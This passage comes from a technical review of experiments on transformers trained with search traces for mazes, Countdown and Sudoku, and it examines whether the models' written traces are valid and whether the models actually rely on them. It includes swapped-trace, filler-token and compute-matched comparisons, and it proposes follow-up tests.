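$$V = q^L$$

With $q = 0.9992$ and $L = 850$, a long but possible trace length on a 30×30 maze, about 51% of traces are valid. So a model that fails the check half the time may be carrying out more than 999 in 1,000 A* steps correctly. At 98% accuracy per line, a model would produce about three valid 400-line traces in 10,000 attempts. It would very probably score 0% on a test set of 1,000 mazes, the same as a model writing nonsense.

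In a test of length generalisation, Valmeekam and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 67.8% to 35.0% and then to 16.2% as the problems became longer, while trace validity fell from 87.9% to 51.8%. These results are hard to interpret because a longer trace gives the model more chances to make an error. A constant error rate per line would explain the fall in validity if the longest traces had about five times as many lines as the shortest, and the fall in accuracy if they had about 4.7 times as many. If the traces grew less than this, the model must also have made more errors per line.

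An increase in errors per line would not necessarily mean that the model has not learned the rule. A transformer has to represent each token's position in the sequence, and networks often handle positions beyond the longest training example badly. The frontier also tends to grow with the search, so the model has to compare more cells before each `close` line, and it could do this correctly for 50 cells but fail at 200.

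Valmeekam and colleagues report only first errors and whole-trace results, but a per-step measure would separate these explanations. Researchers could give the model a correct trace up to each point and ask for the next line, so that an early mistake would not affect later scores. If accuracy stayed at 99.9%, length alone would explain the failures. If it fell as the frontier grew, the model would have learned a procedure that only works within a certain range. The most useful figure would be accuracy on the lines where A* jumps back to an older cell, because the shortcut of continuing towards the goal fails there. The same test on Drunkard's Walk mazes would show whether the Wilson-trained model gets most steps right or almost none.

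Their 2025 version also tested harder Sokoban puzzles, with solutions longer than the training average. A model trained on 50,000 traces solved 1.1% of them and never wrote a valid trace with a correct plan, while a solution-only model solved 18.1%. This is weak evidence about generalisation, because many training puzzles must also have had longer-than-average solutions, so the trace-trained model had probably not learned Sokoban properly.

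### Does a harder maze get a longer trace?

Even when traces contain errors, researchers can use the Pearson and Spearman correlations to check whether the traces get longer on mazes where A* needs more steps. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie along a straight line, so a few extreme values can lower it a lot. The Spearman correlation uses only the rank order of the values. Both equal 1 for a perfect match and are near 0 when there is no relationship.

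| Test mazes for the Wilson-trained model | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Searchformer-style | 0.02 | 0.02 |

On Wilson mazes, ranking the problems by the length of the model's trace gives almost exactly the same order as ranking them by how much work A* does. The Pearson correlation is much lower, which could be because a few traces ran on to the token limit while nearly all the others were about the right length. On Searchformer-style mazes, trace length is unrelated to how much work A* does. Over a mixture of mazes, Valmeekam and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.197 and a Spearman correlation of 0.509 between the two.

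*Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) argues from the same kind of data that trace length reflects how far a problem lies from the training data, and that the problem's difficulty is not a significant factor. The paper attributes the match on Wilson mazes to "approximate recall".

The first claim can't be right for Wilson mazes. They all come from the training distribution, so distance from it cannot explain why some get longer traces than others. Ranking the mazes by trace length also gives almost the same order as ranking them by how much work A* does on them. "Recall" is also a strange word for how the model handles mazes it has never seen, since there are vastly more possible mazes than the 500,000 in training. The model must have learned some way of continuing a trace from the walls and the lines already written, which is a procedure, even if a narrow one.

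Palod and colleagues' argument is stronger outside the training distribution, where a long trace doesn't show that the problem needed one. Within the distribution, the correlations also add less than they seem to, because a perfect copy of an A* trace automatically has the right length. On Wilson mazes, the match in length therefore mostly repeats the finding that the traces are valid.

### Failure on easier mazes

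Failure on nearly empty mazes is more surprising than poor results on longer or more intricate ones, which have many possible explanations. In a nearly empty maze, the path is often almost straight and there are few walls to check.

Su and colleagues ran such a test on Dualformer, their variant of Searchformer trained on traces with randomly chosen parts left out. They trained it on 20×20 mazes with walls in 30% to 50% of the cells, then tested it on mazes with different shares of walls and on rectangular mazes. A maze counted as solved if at least one of 64 attempts reached the goal.

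| Share of walls in 20×20 mazes | Solved | | Rectangular mazes | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | | 20×10 | 100% |
| 20% | 0% | | 20×12 | 95% |
| 30% | 100% | | 20×14 | 100% |
| 40% | 100% | | 20×16 | 73% |
| 50% | 100% | | 20×18 | 100% |
| 60% | 72% | | 20×19 | 100% |

(Su and colleagues give the sample as 50 mazes per case, but scores such as 95% and 73% are impossible with 50 mazes, so some samples must have been of a different size.)

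The zeros are surprising given the lenient criterion. If there were 50 mazes at each density, none of the model's 3,200 attempts at the 10% level reached the goal by any route. Yet the model solved most rectangular mazes, so it has not just memorised what a 20×20 grid looks like. The dip at 20×16, between two sizes with perfect scores, has no obvious explanation.

Su and colleagues suspect that the prompt becomes too short, but the results on rectangular mazes count against this explanation. The prompt lists every wall, with three tokens for each, and does not give the size of the maze. Training mazes had between 120 and 200 walls, while a 20×20 maze has 80 at 20% density and only 40 at 10%. At the training densities, a 20×10 maze has 60 to 100 walls, so its prompt would be about as short as the one for a 20×20 maze at 20% density. If the prompts also listed the unused half of the grid as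 walls, they would contain 260 to 300 walls, far more than any in training. Either way, the model solved every rectangular maze despite the unfamiliar prompt length.

Position encoding is also a weak explanation. Dualformer uses rotary embeddings, which represent how far apart two tokens are, and a shorter prompt contains only distances that also occur in longer ones. Its decoder also writes the trace as a separate sequence, so a shorter prompt should not shift the trace's positions. Longer prompts contain new distances, which may have contributed to the decline at 60% density.

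Palod and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of open space. They took a Wilson-trained model that solved 80% of new Wilson mazes and gave it 100 problems with no obstacles between start and goal. It solved five, and on some of the others it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. Prompt length is unlikely to explain this failure, because the prompts were nearly as long as those in training. Each grid had 416 walls, arranged in four rings around an empty area of 22×22 cells, while a Wilson maze on a grid of this size would have about 451 if its rooms lie on alternate cells.

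The problems are somewhat less trivial than Palod and colleagues suggest. In empty space, every cell in the rectangle between the start and the goal has the same $f$. Their version of A* breaks ties in favour of the oldest cell, so it closes every other cell in the rectangle before it closes the goal. In the example they print, the goal is four steps away and A* closes eight cells. With start and goal placed at random, the average is about 70 cells and the maximum is 484, which is more than the number of open cells in a Wilson maze. The path is trivial, but the trace has a broad frontier with many ties, and the search can reach many cells in more than one way. A model that had learned to search corridors would be unprepared for both. If it did not check for repeated cells, it would also tend to write the endless traces that Palod and colleagues observed.

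Solving only five of the 100 empty grids shows a gap in the learned procedure. It also counts against the idea that these models have a good general solver hidden in their activations and don't rely on the trace they write. An empty grid requires little more than moving towards the goal, so such a solver would have solved far more of them.

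## Does the trace have to be about the problem?

Valmeekam and colleagues trained models on traces that belonged to other mazes. These models did as well as models trained on the correct traces or better, by more than 30 percentage points on some mazes. If a model computed its plan from its trace, this training should have ruined its performance.

### The swapped-trace experiment

They shuffled the traces among the mazes within each of their two sets of 500,000 mazes, one made with Wilson's algorithm and one in the Searchformer style. Each training example then contained a maze, a valid A* trace from an unrelated maze with a different start and goal, and the correct plan for the original maze. They did not change the network design.

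The model was trained on traces unrelated to the maze in the prompt, so at test time it writes a search through an imaginary maze. The validator rejects all of these traces. In about 60% of responses, the first error is closing a cell that is not in the frontier, typically because the trace starts from the wrong cell.

The table shows the share of correct plans on 1,000 new mazes of each kind.

| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Searchformer-style |
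|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, solution only | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Searchformer-style, correct traces | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Searchformer-style, swapped traces | 45.8% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

On Wilson mazes, swapped traces work about as well as correct ones, and both work far better than no trace. The swapped-trace model leads by three points, which is less than the variation between training runs. Its lead on Searchformer-style mazes is real, though. It scored 86.8% against the correct-trace model's 64.9% with different random starting weights, and still reached 86.4% with a different shuffle of the traces. The results don't include a solution-only model trained on Searchformer-style mazes, so we can't tell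 whether swapped traces also beat no trace there.

Shuffling has a simple statistical consequence. Write $x$ for the maze, $z$ for the trace and $y$ for the plan. In the swapped data $z$ is independent of both $x$ and $y$, so

$$p(y \mid x, z) = p(y \mid x)$$

The trace contains no information about the plan, so a model has to work out the plan in its activations, using only the maze in the prompt. The swapped-trace Wilson model therefore solves mazes internally, and it does so well, finding the only route through a 30×30 maze five times out of six.

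### Why a wrong trace can beat a right one

If a model derives its plan from its trace, any mistake in the trace can carry over into the plan. The model also has to finish the trace before it can write a plan, and on unfamiliar mazes some correct-trace models keep writing until they reach the length limit. The swapped-trace model avoids both problems because it works with any typical trace, which it can write without using the maze.

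The error counts fit this explanation. Across the five kinds of maze combined, 31.1% of responses from the Searchformer-style model trained on correct traces contain a malformed line, compared with 4.5% from the one trained on swapped traces. This 27-point gap is larger than the swapped-trace model's 17-point lead in average accuracy (62.1% against 44.7%), so malformed responses could account for the entire lead if most of them end without a correct plan.

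On this explanation, models trained on correct traces do badly because they rely on the traces they write and write them imperfectly. Lehnert and colleagues' models wrote perfect traces for more than 90% of similar mazes, so better training on correct traces might well close the gap.

The scoring rule, which accepts needlessly long plans, probably helps the swapped-trace models too. Caves have many routes to the goal, so an internal solver that heads roughly towards it and steers around obstacles could find one. Wilson mazes have only one route, and on those mazes the swapped-trace Searchformer-style model falls to 45.8%.

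### Mixing correct and swapped traces

Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on 50,000 Wilson mazes of which only some had swapped traces. Plan accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. Accuracy was higher when none or all of the traces were swapped, and the model trained only on swapped traces matched or beat the one trained only on correct traces. They conclude that traces need to be consistent to improve accuracy, but do not need to be correct.

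"Consistent" is vague here, and a more ordinary explanation also predicts the dip. A model trained on correct traces can most easily get the plan by reading it off the trace, while one trained on swapped traces has to solve the maze internally. A mixed dataset therefore teaches two skills with fewer examples of each, and the model also has to work out which one the current trace requires. If models ignored their traces in both cases, mixing would matter much less, so the dip is some evidence that models trained on correct traces do use them.

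The validity figures support the same conclusion. When half the training traces were swapped, 81% of the correct plans still followed a valid trace. Either the model wrote relevant traces more often than they occurred in its training data, or relevant traces led to correct plans more often than irrelevant ones did. When three quarters were swapped, 30% of the correct plans followed a valid trace.

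The dip is too small to support strong conclusions. In the 2025 version of the paper, a model trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes with correct traces scored 50.1%, lower than any of the mixtures. Differences between runs or settings can evidently be larger than the dip.

Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that irrelevant traces may help by acting as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, which need not mean anything to a person. *Position* similarly suggests that the tokens give the model a scaffold for fitting the solutions. These ideas describe the effect more than they explain it, since a relevant trace also makes a correct answer more likely.

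### Extra tokens as extra computation

A trace could help even if its tokens are meaningless, because it gives the network extra computation. At each position, the network can compute something about the maze and store it in the activations for use at later positions. A swapped trace would then serve as a few thousand positions of working space.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that a trace can help a transformer even when it contains nothing about the problem. They gave a small transformer a list of number tuples and asked whether any three of them sum to zero, digit by digit, modulo 10. With lists of 12 tuples, models that first produced a row of dots got 100% right, while models that answered immediately got 66%, which is near chance.

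But the dots worked only when half of the training examples showed written working in which no step depended on an earlier one, so that the network could carry out the steps in parallel. Models trained on dots alone reached about 71% on a slightly longer version of the task, no better than models that answered immediately. When the steps in the written working did depend on earlier results, eight of nine training runs failed to transfer to dots.

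This fits poorly with the extra-computation explanation. Nearly every step in an A* trace depends on earlier ones, and the fully swapped data contain no relevant working. By analogy with Pfau and colleagues' results, the maze models should not have learned to use the extra positions. The results may differ because a plan gives the network feedback on every step of the path, while the tuple task gives it a single true or false.

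Pause tokens are a closer parallel. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained a one-billion-parameter language model on text containing a meaningless pause token. With pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning, the model improved on eight of nine tasks, including a gain of 18 percentage points on a reading-comprehension test. With pauses only in fine-tuning, the results were mixed. Like the model pretrained with pauses, the swapped-trace models had their extra tokens from the start of training.

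Longer traces don't automatically help. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained on shortest-path problems became slightly less accurate when their traces were padded with predictable redundant steps and the total number of training tokens stayed fixed. The traces already contained relevant working, so the models may have had little use for the extra length.

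#### What meaningless tokens can add in theory

Extra token positions let a network do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. The number of layers limits how many operations can build on one another, unless the network writes an intermediate result as a token and reads it back. A model trained on swapped traces cannot use its trace this way without departing from its training data.

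*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) makes this precise for a slightly idealised transformer with a fixed number of layers. If the number of blank tokens can grow as any polynomial in the input length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length. Deciding whether two points in a graph are connected isn't one of them, under a common conjecture that *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains.

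Like Gai and colleagues' result, that limit concerns networks of unlimited size. For a maze of fixed size, enough layers will do. A construction in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows how many. Let $B_0(i,j)$ be true if cells $i$ and $j$ are the same or adjacent, and compute

$$B_\ell(i,j) = \bigvee_k \left[ B_{\ell-1}(i,k) \wedge B_{\ell-1}(k,j) \right]$$

so that $i$ and $j$ count as connected if both are connected to some cell $k$. Each round doubles the distance covered. A 30×30 Wilson maze has about 450 open cells, so nine rounds are enough, and at two layers per round that makes 18 layers, a normal depth for a language model. The catch is space. The construction needs a blank token for every combination of three cells, or about 91 million. A trace has a few thousand tokens, so the trained models must use some cheaper method that takes advantage of the structure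 of mazes.

Merrill and Sabharwal also prove that extra tokens can make up for a limitation of decoder-only models, a result that may matter more in practice. In these models, which include the ones that Valmeekam and colleagues trained, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The network therefore processes the first walls in the prompt without any information about the later ones. Tokens that come after the prompt can draw on the whole maze. If there are as many of them as the prompt's length times the number of layers, the model can do anything that a model in which every token can draw on every other could do.

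A Wilson maze takes about 1,350 tokens to describe, so a 2,700-token trace has room for two copies of the description. A solution-only model has almost no room for copies. If irrelevant traces help because they provide this room, they should help Searchformer less, since its encoder already attends to the maze in both directions.

### Practice with mazes, or a weak baseline

A trace from another maze still contains a lot of information about mazes in general. To predict its next token, a network has to learn which coordinates are adjacent, how corridors continue and how distance to the goal changes with each step. A trace also adds thousands of training tokens to the few hundred in a plan. Predicting traces may therefore be a side task that helps the network build an internal map of the grid, which it then uses to solve the maze in the prompt.

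The solution-only model may also have needed more training. Valmeekam and colleagues report a single set of training settings for all their models. With 250,000 steps of eight examples each, every maze came up about four times. The solution-only model had far fewer tokens to learn from at each step, and its score of 10% on the kind of maze it trained on suggests it was far from its limit. Lehnert and colleagues found that solution-only models catch up when they get much more data. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained model on solutions alone, and it solved 99.7% of Wilson mazes.

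Three experiments would help to separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Replace every trace with dots | Train on swapped traces, then on solutions only | Train the solution-only model much longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | As good as swapped traces | The advantage disappears | It stays behind |
| Practice with mazes | Little gain | The advantage remains | It catches up slowly, if at all |
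| Weak baseline | No clear prediction | Little lasting advantage | It catches up |

Valmeekam and colleagues report none of the three. More than one explanation could be true, since a network that learns slowly from solutions alone might benefit from both practice with mazes and working space.

### Swapped traces in school arithmetic

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same authors, repeated the experiment on a different task with a far better-trained baseline. It used iGSM, which generates artificial school maths problems. Each problem states how some quantities depend on others, for example that each salt marsh has three more manatees than each manatee has ileums, and asks for the value of one quantity. All arithmetic is modulo 23. The correct trace computes the necessary quantities one at a time. A problem's difficulty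 is measured by the number of operations it needs, and the training problems needed at most 15.

They trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on about 51 million freshly generated problems.

| Operations needed | Correct traces | Swapped traces | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 100% | 82.3% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 36.6% | 58.2% |
| 15 | 98.8% | 19.9% | 24.7% |
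| 20 | 83.3% | 16.5% | 18.0% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, so the swapped-trace and no-trace models have learned almost nothing on the hardest problems. Over the whole training range, the no-trace model solved 87.6% of problems and the swapped-trace model solved 81.7%. Giving each problem a wrong trace with the right number of operations made no difference.

Irrelevant traces therefore did not help here, which is evidence against a general benefit from extra tokens or from practice with traces. It also makes the weak-baseline explanation of the maze results more plausible, though the tasks differ in other ways. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar mazes change the layout within a grid of fixed size, while harder iGSM problems require more steps that build on one another. If so, swapped-trace models should fall behind correct-trace models on larger mazes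 with longer paths. So far, the maze results do not show this gap. Both Wilson-trained models score about 53% on depth-first mazes, which have the longest corridors.

Instead of swapping traces, Puduppully and colleagues also tried shuffling the tokens in the first part of each training trace and leaving the rest intact. With the first 30% of sentences scrambled, the model solved 74.9% of 15-operation problems, three times as many as the no-trace model, although the checker rejected every trace it wrote. The scrambled part still contains the problem's names and values, and the intact part still computes the remaining steps. So a trace can be useful even when it is invalid, but on problems that need many steps, it did have to be about the problem.

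### Useful in training or used at run time

The swapped-trace experiment shows that a transformer can reach high accuracy on these mazes without a relevant trace. It does not show that a transformer trained on relevant traces ignores them, because training rewards using the trace when it determines the plan and ignoring it when it is useless.

Valmeekam and colleagues write that intermediate tokens can have an interpretable meaning but need not have one. They go further and suggest that the meaning people find in traces may be a coincidence of the training data rather than a sign of what the model computes. The follow-up on school arithmetic is more cautious, stating that an invalid trace does not show that the model lacks useful internal reasoning.

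The errors made by correct-trace models suggest that these models do depend on their traces. When the correct-trace Searchformer-style model makes an error in its trace, it reaches the goal only about one time in ten, or at most about one in five if malformed responses are excluded. Its swapped-trace counterpart reaches the goal 62% of the time, though its traces are always invalid. Errors are more common on difficult mazes, which explains part of the difference, but a model that ignored its trace should not do this much worse when the trace is wrong.

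A researcher could test this directly by editing the trace while the model is writing it and checking whether the plan changes. The edited trace should still be legal, because an illegal one might disrupt the model's output even if the model doesn't normally use the trace. Mazes with two equally short routes are ideal. In Lehnert and colleagues' 3×3 example, A* breaks a tie by closing (0,0), and the plan goes through that cell. The researcher could change the line to `close 1 1 c2 c1`, adjust the `create` lines that follow, and let the model continue. If the model computes the plan from the trace, the path should now go through (1,1). If it solves the maze internally, the edit should make no difference. Models trained with random tie-breaking would suit this test best, since their training data includes both choices.

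Valmeekam and colleagues report no test of this kind, but others have run similar tests on different formal tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) describes replacing intermediate results in the traces of two synthetic tasks. The final answers often changed to match the new values, so the models were using the values in their traces.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the case at issue, because its models can solve the problems without a trace. Two versions of one language model, from different stages of training, answered 99% and 98% of the problems correctly with no written reasoning. The researchers then gave each version traces written by the other. The earlier version's traces ended in a wrong answer on ten problems that both versions could solve unaided. Replacing these traces with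 the later version's raised accuracy by seven points for the earlier version and four points for the later one. The models evidently followed the traces they were given even when they could have done better alone. A model can therefore be highly accurate without a relevant trace and still rely on one when it is present.

Edit tests also have pitfalls. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), a study of a navigation model, points out that a model might copy a phrase such as "turn right" from an edited trace without following the reasoning around it. This is less likely with an A* trace, which never lists the path. If the plan doesn't change after an edit, the result is also ambiguous, because a model that normally uses its trace might notice the edit and correct for it.

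We don't yet know whether the swapped-trace models solve the maze while they write the irrelevant trace or only when they begin the plan. Transplanting activations could settle this, though editing the text can't. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) used this method in *Reading Between the Dots* on large language models that answer questions more accurately after a row of dots. On systems of equations, dots raised the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek V3, from 31% to 61%. When they copied the stored activations at the dots from one problem into another, the model's answer changed in about 35% of cases, and in 6% it became the answer to the problem the activations came from. If the same transplant between two mazes shifted the plan towards the route for the maze the activations came from, it would show that the network had been solving the maze while writing a trace about something else.

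## What is learned from traces of many imperfect searches?

A* always finds a shortest path, so a model that copies it perfectly solves every maze. Gandhi and colleagues instead used Countdown traces from twelve less reliable strategies, which differ in how they choose what to explore next and together fail on 43% of the problems. A model trained on this mixture has no single algorithm to copy, and even a perfect copy of one strategy would leave many problems unsolved.

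### What the traces leave out

One example problem is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. The usual count of 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 sequences is an upper limit, because the game allows only whole numbers. Here, none of the six possible first divisions gives a whole number, so only 18 of the 24 first moves are legal.

A trace in the Stream of Search format consists mostly of a few kinds of line.

| Line from the example | What it records |
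|---|---|
| `Current State: 18:[24, 36, 30], Operations: ['74-44=30']` | The target, the numbers left, and the moves that led here |
| `Exploring Operation: 36-24=12, Resulting Numbers: [30, 12]` | A move and the numbers it would leave |
| `Generated Node #0,0,0` | A label for the new state, which also identifies its parent, `#0,0` |
| `Moving to Node #0,4` | A jump to a state on another branch |
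| `18,18 equal: Goal Reached` | A comparison of the result with the target |

The search in this example lists five of the 18 legal first moves, all of them subtractions. It then lists five follow-up moves for each of the five results, which gives 25 states with two numbers each. It returns to the first of these states, which contains 30 and 12, and 30 − 12 makes 18. The winning move was the first one listed at every level, so a depth-first search that tried the same moves in the same order would have finished in three moves. This breadth-first search listed 28 others as well.

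The text doesn't include a reason for choosing those five subtractions over the other 13 moves. Gandhi and colleagues wrote out the current state, the goal, the choice of what to explore, the backtracking and the goal checks, but they left out the heuristic values and the pruning, so discarded states never appear in the trace.

The searches used two heuristics. The sum heuristic measures how far the sum of the remaining numbers is from the target, and the multiply heuristic measures how far that sum is from the nearest factor of the target. Breadth-first search has five versions, which keep only the best one, two, three, four or five states at each expansion. Depth-first search discards any state whose distance is greater than the target. Each of these six kinds of search can use either heuristic, which gives twelve strategies.

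Keeping track of the tree is easier in this format than in an A* trace, because each label identifies the parent and much of the work is copying an earlier state. Choosing the next state is harder, because the right choice depends on a heuristic and a strategy that the text doesn't identify.

### Twice the accuracy of a single clean answer

Gandhi and colleagues trained a 250-million-parameter model on 500,000 of these traces. They limited the problems to four numbers because a search with five can be as long as 60,000 tokens, and their model could handle only 4,096. The targets ranged from 10 to 100, and a tenth of the targets were kept out of the training data.

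They trained the solution-only model on the same problems for the same number of steps. For the example above, its training text contains a different solution from the one in the trace: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, 98 − 80 = 18. Its training data had a correct solution to each of the 500,000 problems, while only about 285,000 of the search traces reached one.

The trace-trained model still did much better, solving 51.27% of 10,000 new problems compared with 25.73% for the solution-only model. It solved 49.0% of problems whose targets were absent from training, so it had not just memorised ways of making particular numbers. It scored slightly below the average of the twelve strategies that produced its training data. A program did the arithmetic and kept track of the tree for those strategies, while the model had to do both itself.

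The model made far more errors in arithmetic than in keeping track of the search tree. An average trace contained 2.2 arithmetic errors but only 0.008 exploration errors, in which the model jumps to a state that has no parent in the tree. The paper's text gives the exploration figure as a rate of 0.8%, but its error table counts errors per trace, so the figure means one error per 125 traces. Other errors, such as a state with the wrong set of numbers, were also rare.

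Most of these traces would probably fail the standard that Valmeekam and colleagues applied to mazes, where one error invalidates a trace. If the arithmetic errors were spread at random, only about one trace in ten would contain none. But a wrong sum in an abandoned branch doesn't affect a solution found elsewhere in the trace. Gandhi and colleagues counted a problem as solved if the trace contained a correct path to the target, which suits a search that has many independent chances to succeed.

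### A blend of strategies, switching or noise

To find out which strategy the model was using, Gandhi and colleagues compared its traces with those of the programs in two ways. The first, alignment of correctness, is the correlation between two searchers' successes and failures on the same problems. It doesn't depend on the steps they took, so two quite different searches can score highly because the same problems are easy for both.

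The second measure compares the searches themselves. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the sets of states in two traces for the same problem, their overlap is

$$\frac{|T_1 \cap T_2|}{\max(|T_1|, |T_2|)}$$

averaged over all the problems. The model came closest to depth-first search with the sum heuristic, at 0.57, and was furthest from breadth-first search with the sum heuristic and a width of five, at 0.27. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that it does not rely mainly on any one strategy.

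A difference in length alone can lower the overlap score. If the model lists 60 states and a wide breadth-first search lists 120, the overlap can't exceed 0.5, even if the search visited every state in the model's trace. Some of the model's distance from the widest search may therefore reflect how many states that search lists.

A larger problem is that an average can't distinguish a model that blends strategies from one that switches between them. Imagine a model that picks one of the twelve strategies at random for each problem and copies it perfectly. Let $\bar{o}$ be the average overlap between depth-first search and the other eleven strategies. The model's expected overlap with depth-first search is then

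$$\frac{1}{12} + \frac{11}{12}\,\bar{o}$$

which equals 0.57 if $\bar{o}$ is about 0.53. So a score of 0.57 could come from a model that never departs from its training strategies. The best match for each individual problem would be more informative. A model that switches would almost always be close to one of the twelve, while a model that blends would often be some distance from all of them.

Next-token training should in principle produce switching. If $s$ stands for the strategy and $y_{<t}$ for the text so far, including the problem, the best possible prediction of the next token is

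$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \sum_s p(s \mid y_{<t})\; p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, s)$$

At the start, all twelve strategies are possible. After a few lines, the text rules out most of them. For example, a search that has listed three first moves without following any of them can't be depth-first. If the model samples each token from its predicted probabilities, it should therefore settle into one strategy per problem. If it always takes the most likely token, it follows the majority of the remaining strategies wherever they differ, and may produce a search that none of the twelve would have carried out. Such a blend would come from how the model is run and would not be a new strategy.

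In *Learning to Reason, Insights from Language Modeling*, a talk on his group's work, Goodman (2024) described the outcome as a "sort of bad mixture of heuristics" because the model does no better than the searches it learned from. This counts against a useful blend, since a model that combined the strengths of several strategies should beat their average. But a model that copied a random strategy with some arithmetic errors would also score a little below average, so "mixture" could just as well mean that the model switches between strategies.

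In newer experiments with the same format, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, trained 54 transformers of different shapes on breadth-first traces, depth-first traces or an equal mixture. Averaged over three test sets, the models solved 46.5% of problems after breadth-first training, 51.5% after depth-first training and 51.6% after training on the mixture. A model that used each kind of search half the time should solve about 49.0%, the midpoint. The mixture-trained models did better, which suggests that they either relied more on depth-first search or chose well between the two.

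Zhang and colleagues describe these models as alternating between the two styles, but accuracy figures can't confirm this. The scores also can't be compared with the 51.27% that Gandhi and colleagues reported, because Zhang and colleagues included easier problems with three numbers, required their models to finish within 512 tokens, and tested them on many problems that had appeared in training.

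Switching with a bias towards depth-first search would fit all of these results. Noise must play some part, because the arithmetic errors create states that no program would visit. However, successful traces average 75 states, and two errors in a trace of that length are too few to explain an overlap as low as 0.57 unless they usually come near the start and affect everything after them.

### The same compute spent on guesses

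The comparison that gave 51% against 26% allowed each model one response per problem. The trace-trained model could test many possible answers within its long response, while the solution-only model got a single guess. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) asked which model does better when both get the same amount of computation.

They let the trace-trained model write up to 4,096 tokens and let the solution-only model spend the same compute on many independent answers. A problem counted as solved if any of the answers was correct. To measure the compute, they estimated the number of operations needed to write a response of $T$ tokens:

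$$C = L\left(F\,T + d\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the network's width, and $F$ is the work each layer does on a token apart from comparing it with other tokens. The second term grows with the square of the length because each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so one long response takes more compute than several short ones with the same total length. For the 17-million-parameter Countdown model, a 4,096-token trace takes as much compute as 23 answers of 256 tokens, although it is only as long as 16 of them.

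Qin and colleagues also controlled the training data more tightly. All their Countdown traces came from depth-first search with the sum heuristic, which solved 57% of 500,000 problems. To make the solution-only data, they took the successful traces and cut out everything except the winning path. Both models therefore saw the same solutions in the same notation, and both trained until they stopped improving. (One of the printed traces continues from a state whose numbers add up to 51 when the target is 16. The pruning rule described in the paper would have discarded this state, so the program must have used a somewhat different rule.)

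The second task was Sudoku, on hard boards with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. The search first uses seven standard human techniques to rule out digits. When these no longer help, it guesses a digit and continues, returning to the guess if some cell has no possible digit left. In one printed trace, the search puts a 3 in a top-row cell and then tries both options for another cell in that row. Both lead to contradictions, so it goes back and replaces the 3 with a 9. The search solves about 98% of the boards.

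On Countdown, the solution-only model did better at every compute budget. The trace-trained model solved 102 of the 200 test problems with its full 4,096 tokens, almost exactly matching the accuracy Gandhi and colleagues found with a model 15 times as large. Qin and colleagues give no exact figure for the solution-only model at this budget, but they say it performed comparably to a later version of the trace-trained model that reached nearly 70% after reinforcement learning. On Sudoku, the trace-trained model did better at every budget.

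The solution-only model's accuracy rose steadily each time its budget doubled, while the trace-trained model gained less and less from longer traces. Qin and colleagues attribute this partly to the growing amount of computation attention requires and partly to the difficulty of keeping track of visited states in a long text. On Countdown, there may also be a simpler reason. A depth-first search that has pruned the correct branch can't recover it by continuing, so extra tokens don't help a model that copies the search faithfully.

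### Copying the mistakes of depth-first search

Qin and colleagues counted the mistakes made on each problem that a model solved. For depth-first search and the trace-trained model, a mistake is a complete sequence of moves that misses the target. For the solution-only model, they used the number of answers it needed. The trace-trained model tended to make more mistakes on problems where depth-first search also made more. The solution-only model needed fewer than ten answers for most of the problems it solved, often where depth-first search had made far more mistakes.

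They then fixed a limit on mistakes and compared the set of problems solved within it, $A$ for depth-first search and $B$ for the model, using the Jaccard index:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. It was high for the trace-trained model and low for the solution-only model. Qin and colleagues take this as evidence that the solution-only model uses a significantly different strategy.

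The low index is weaker evidence than it looks, because the index also falls when one searcher solves more problems than the other. If depth-first search solves 20 problems within the limit and the solution-only model solves 100, the index can't exceed 0.2, even if the 100 include all 20. The counts are also not quite equivalent, because a mistake in a trace may add only a few lines after a shared beginning, while the solution-only model has to write a whole new answer.

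The high index for the trace-trained model is more informative, because it suggests that the model learned the search procedure itself, including its poor choices. A model that had learned only what the log looks like would not be expected to find the same problems easy as depth-first search does, or to make many mistakes on the same problems. A model with a better heuristic should have avoided some of those mistakes.

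This result also helps explain the low overlaps that Gandhi and colleagues found. A much smaller transformer follows one strategy closely when all its training traces come from that strategy. The 250-million-parameter model's low overlap with each of its twelve strategies is therefore more likely due to its varied training data than to an inability to copy.

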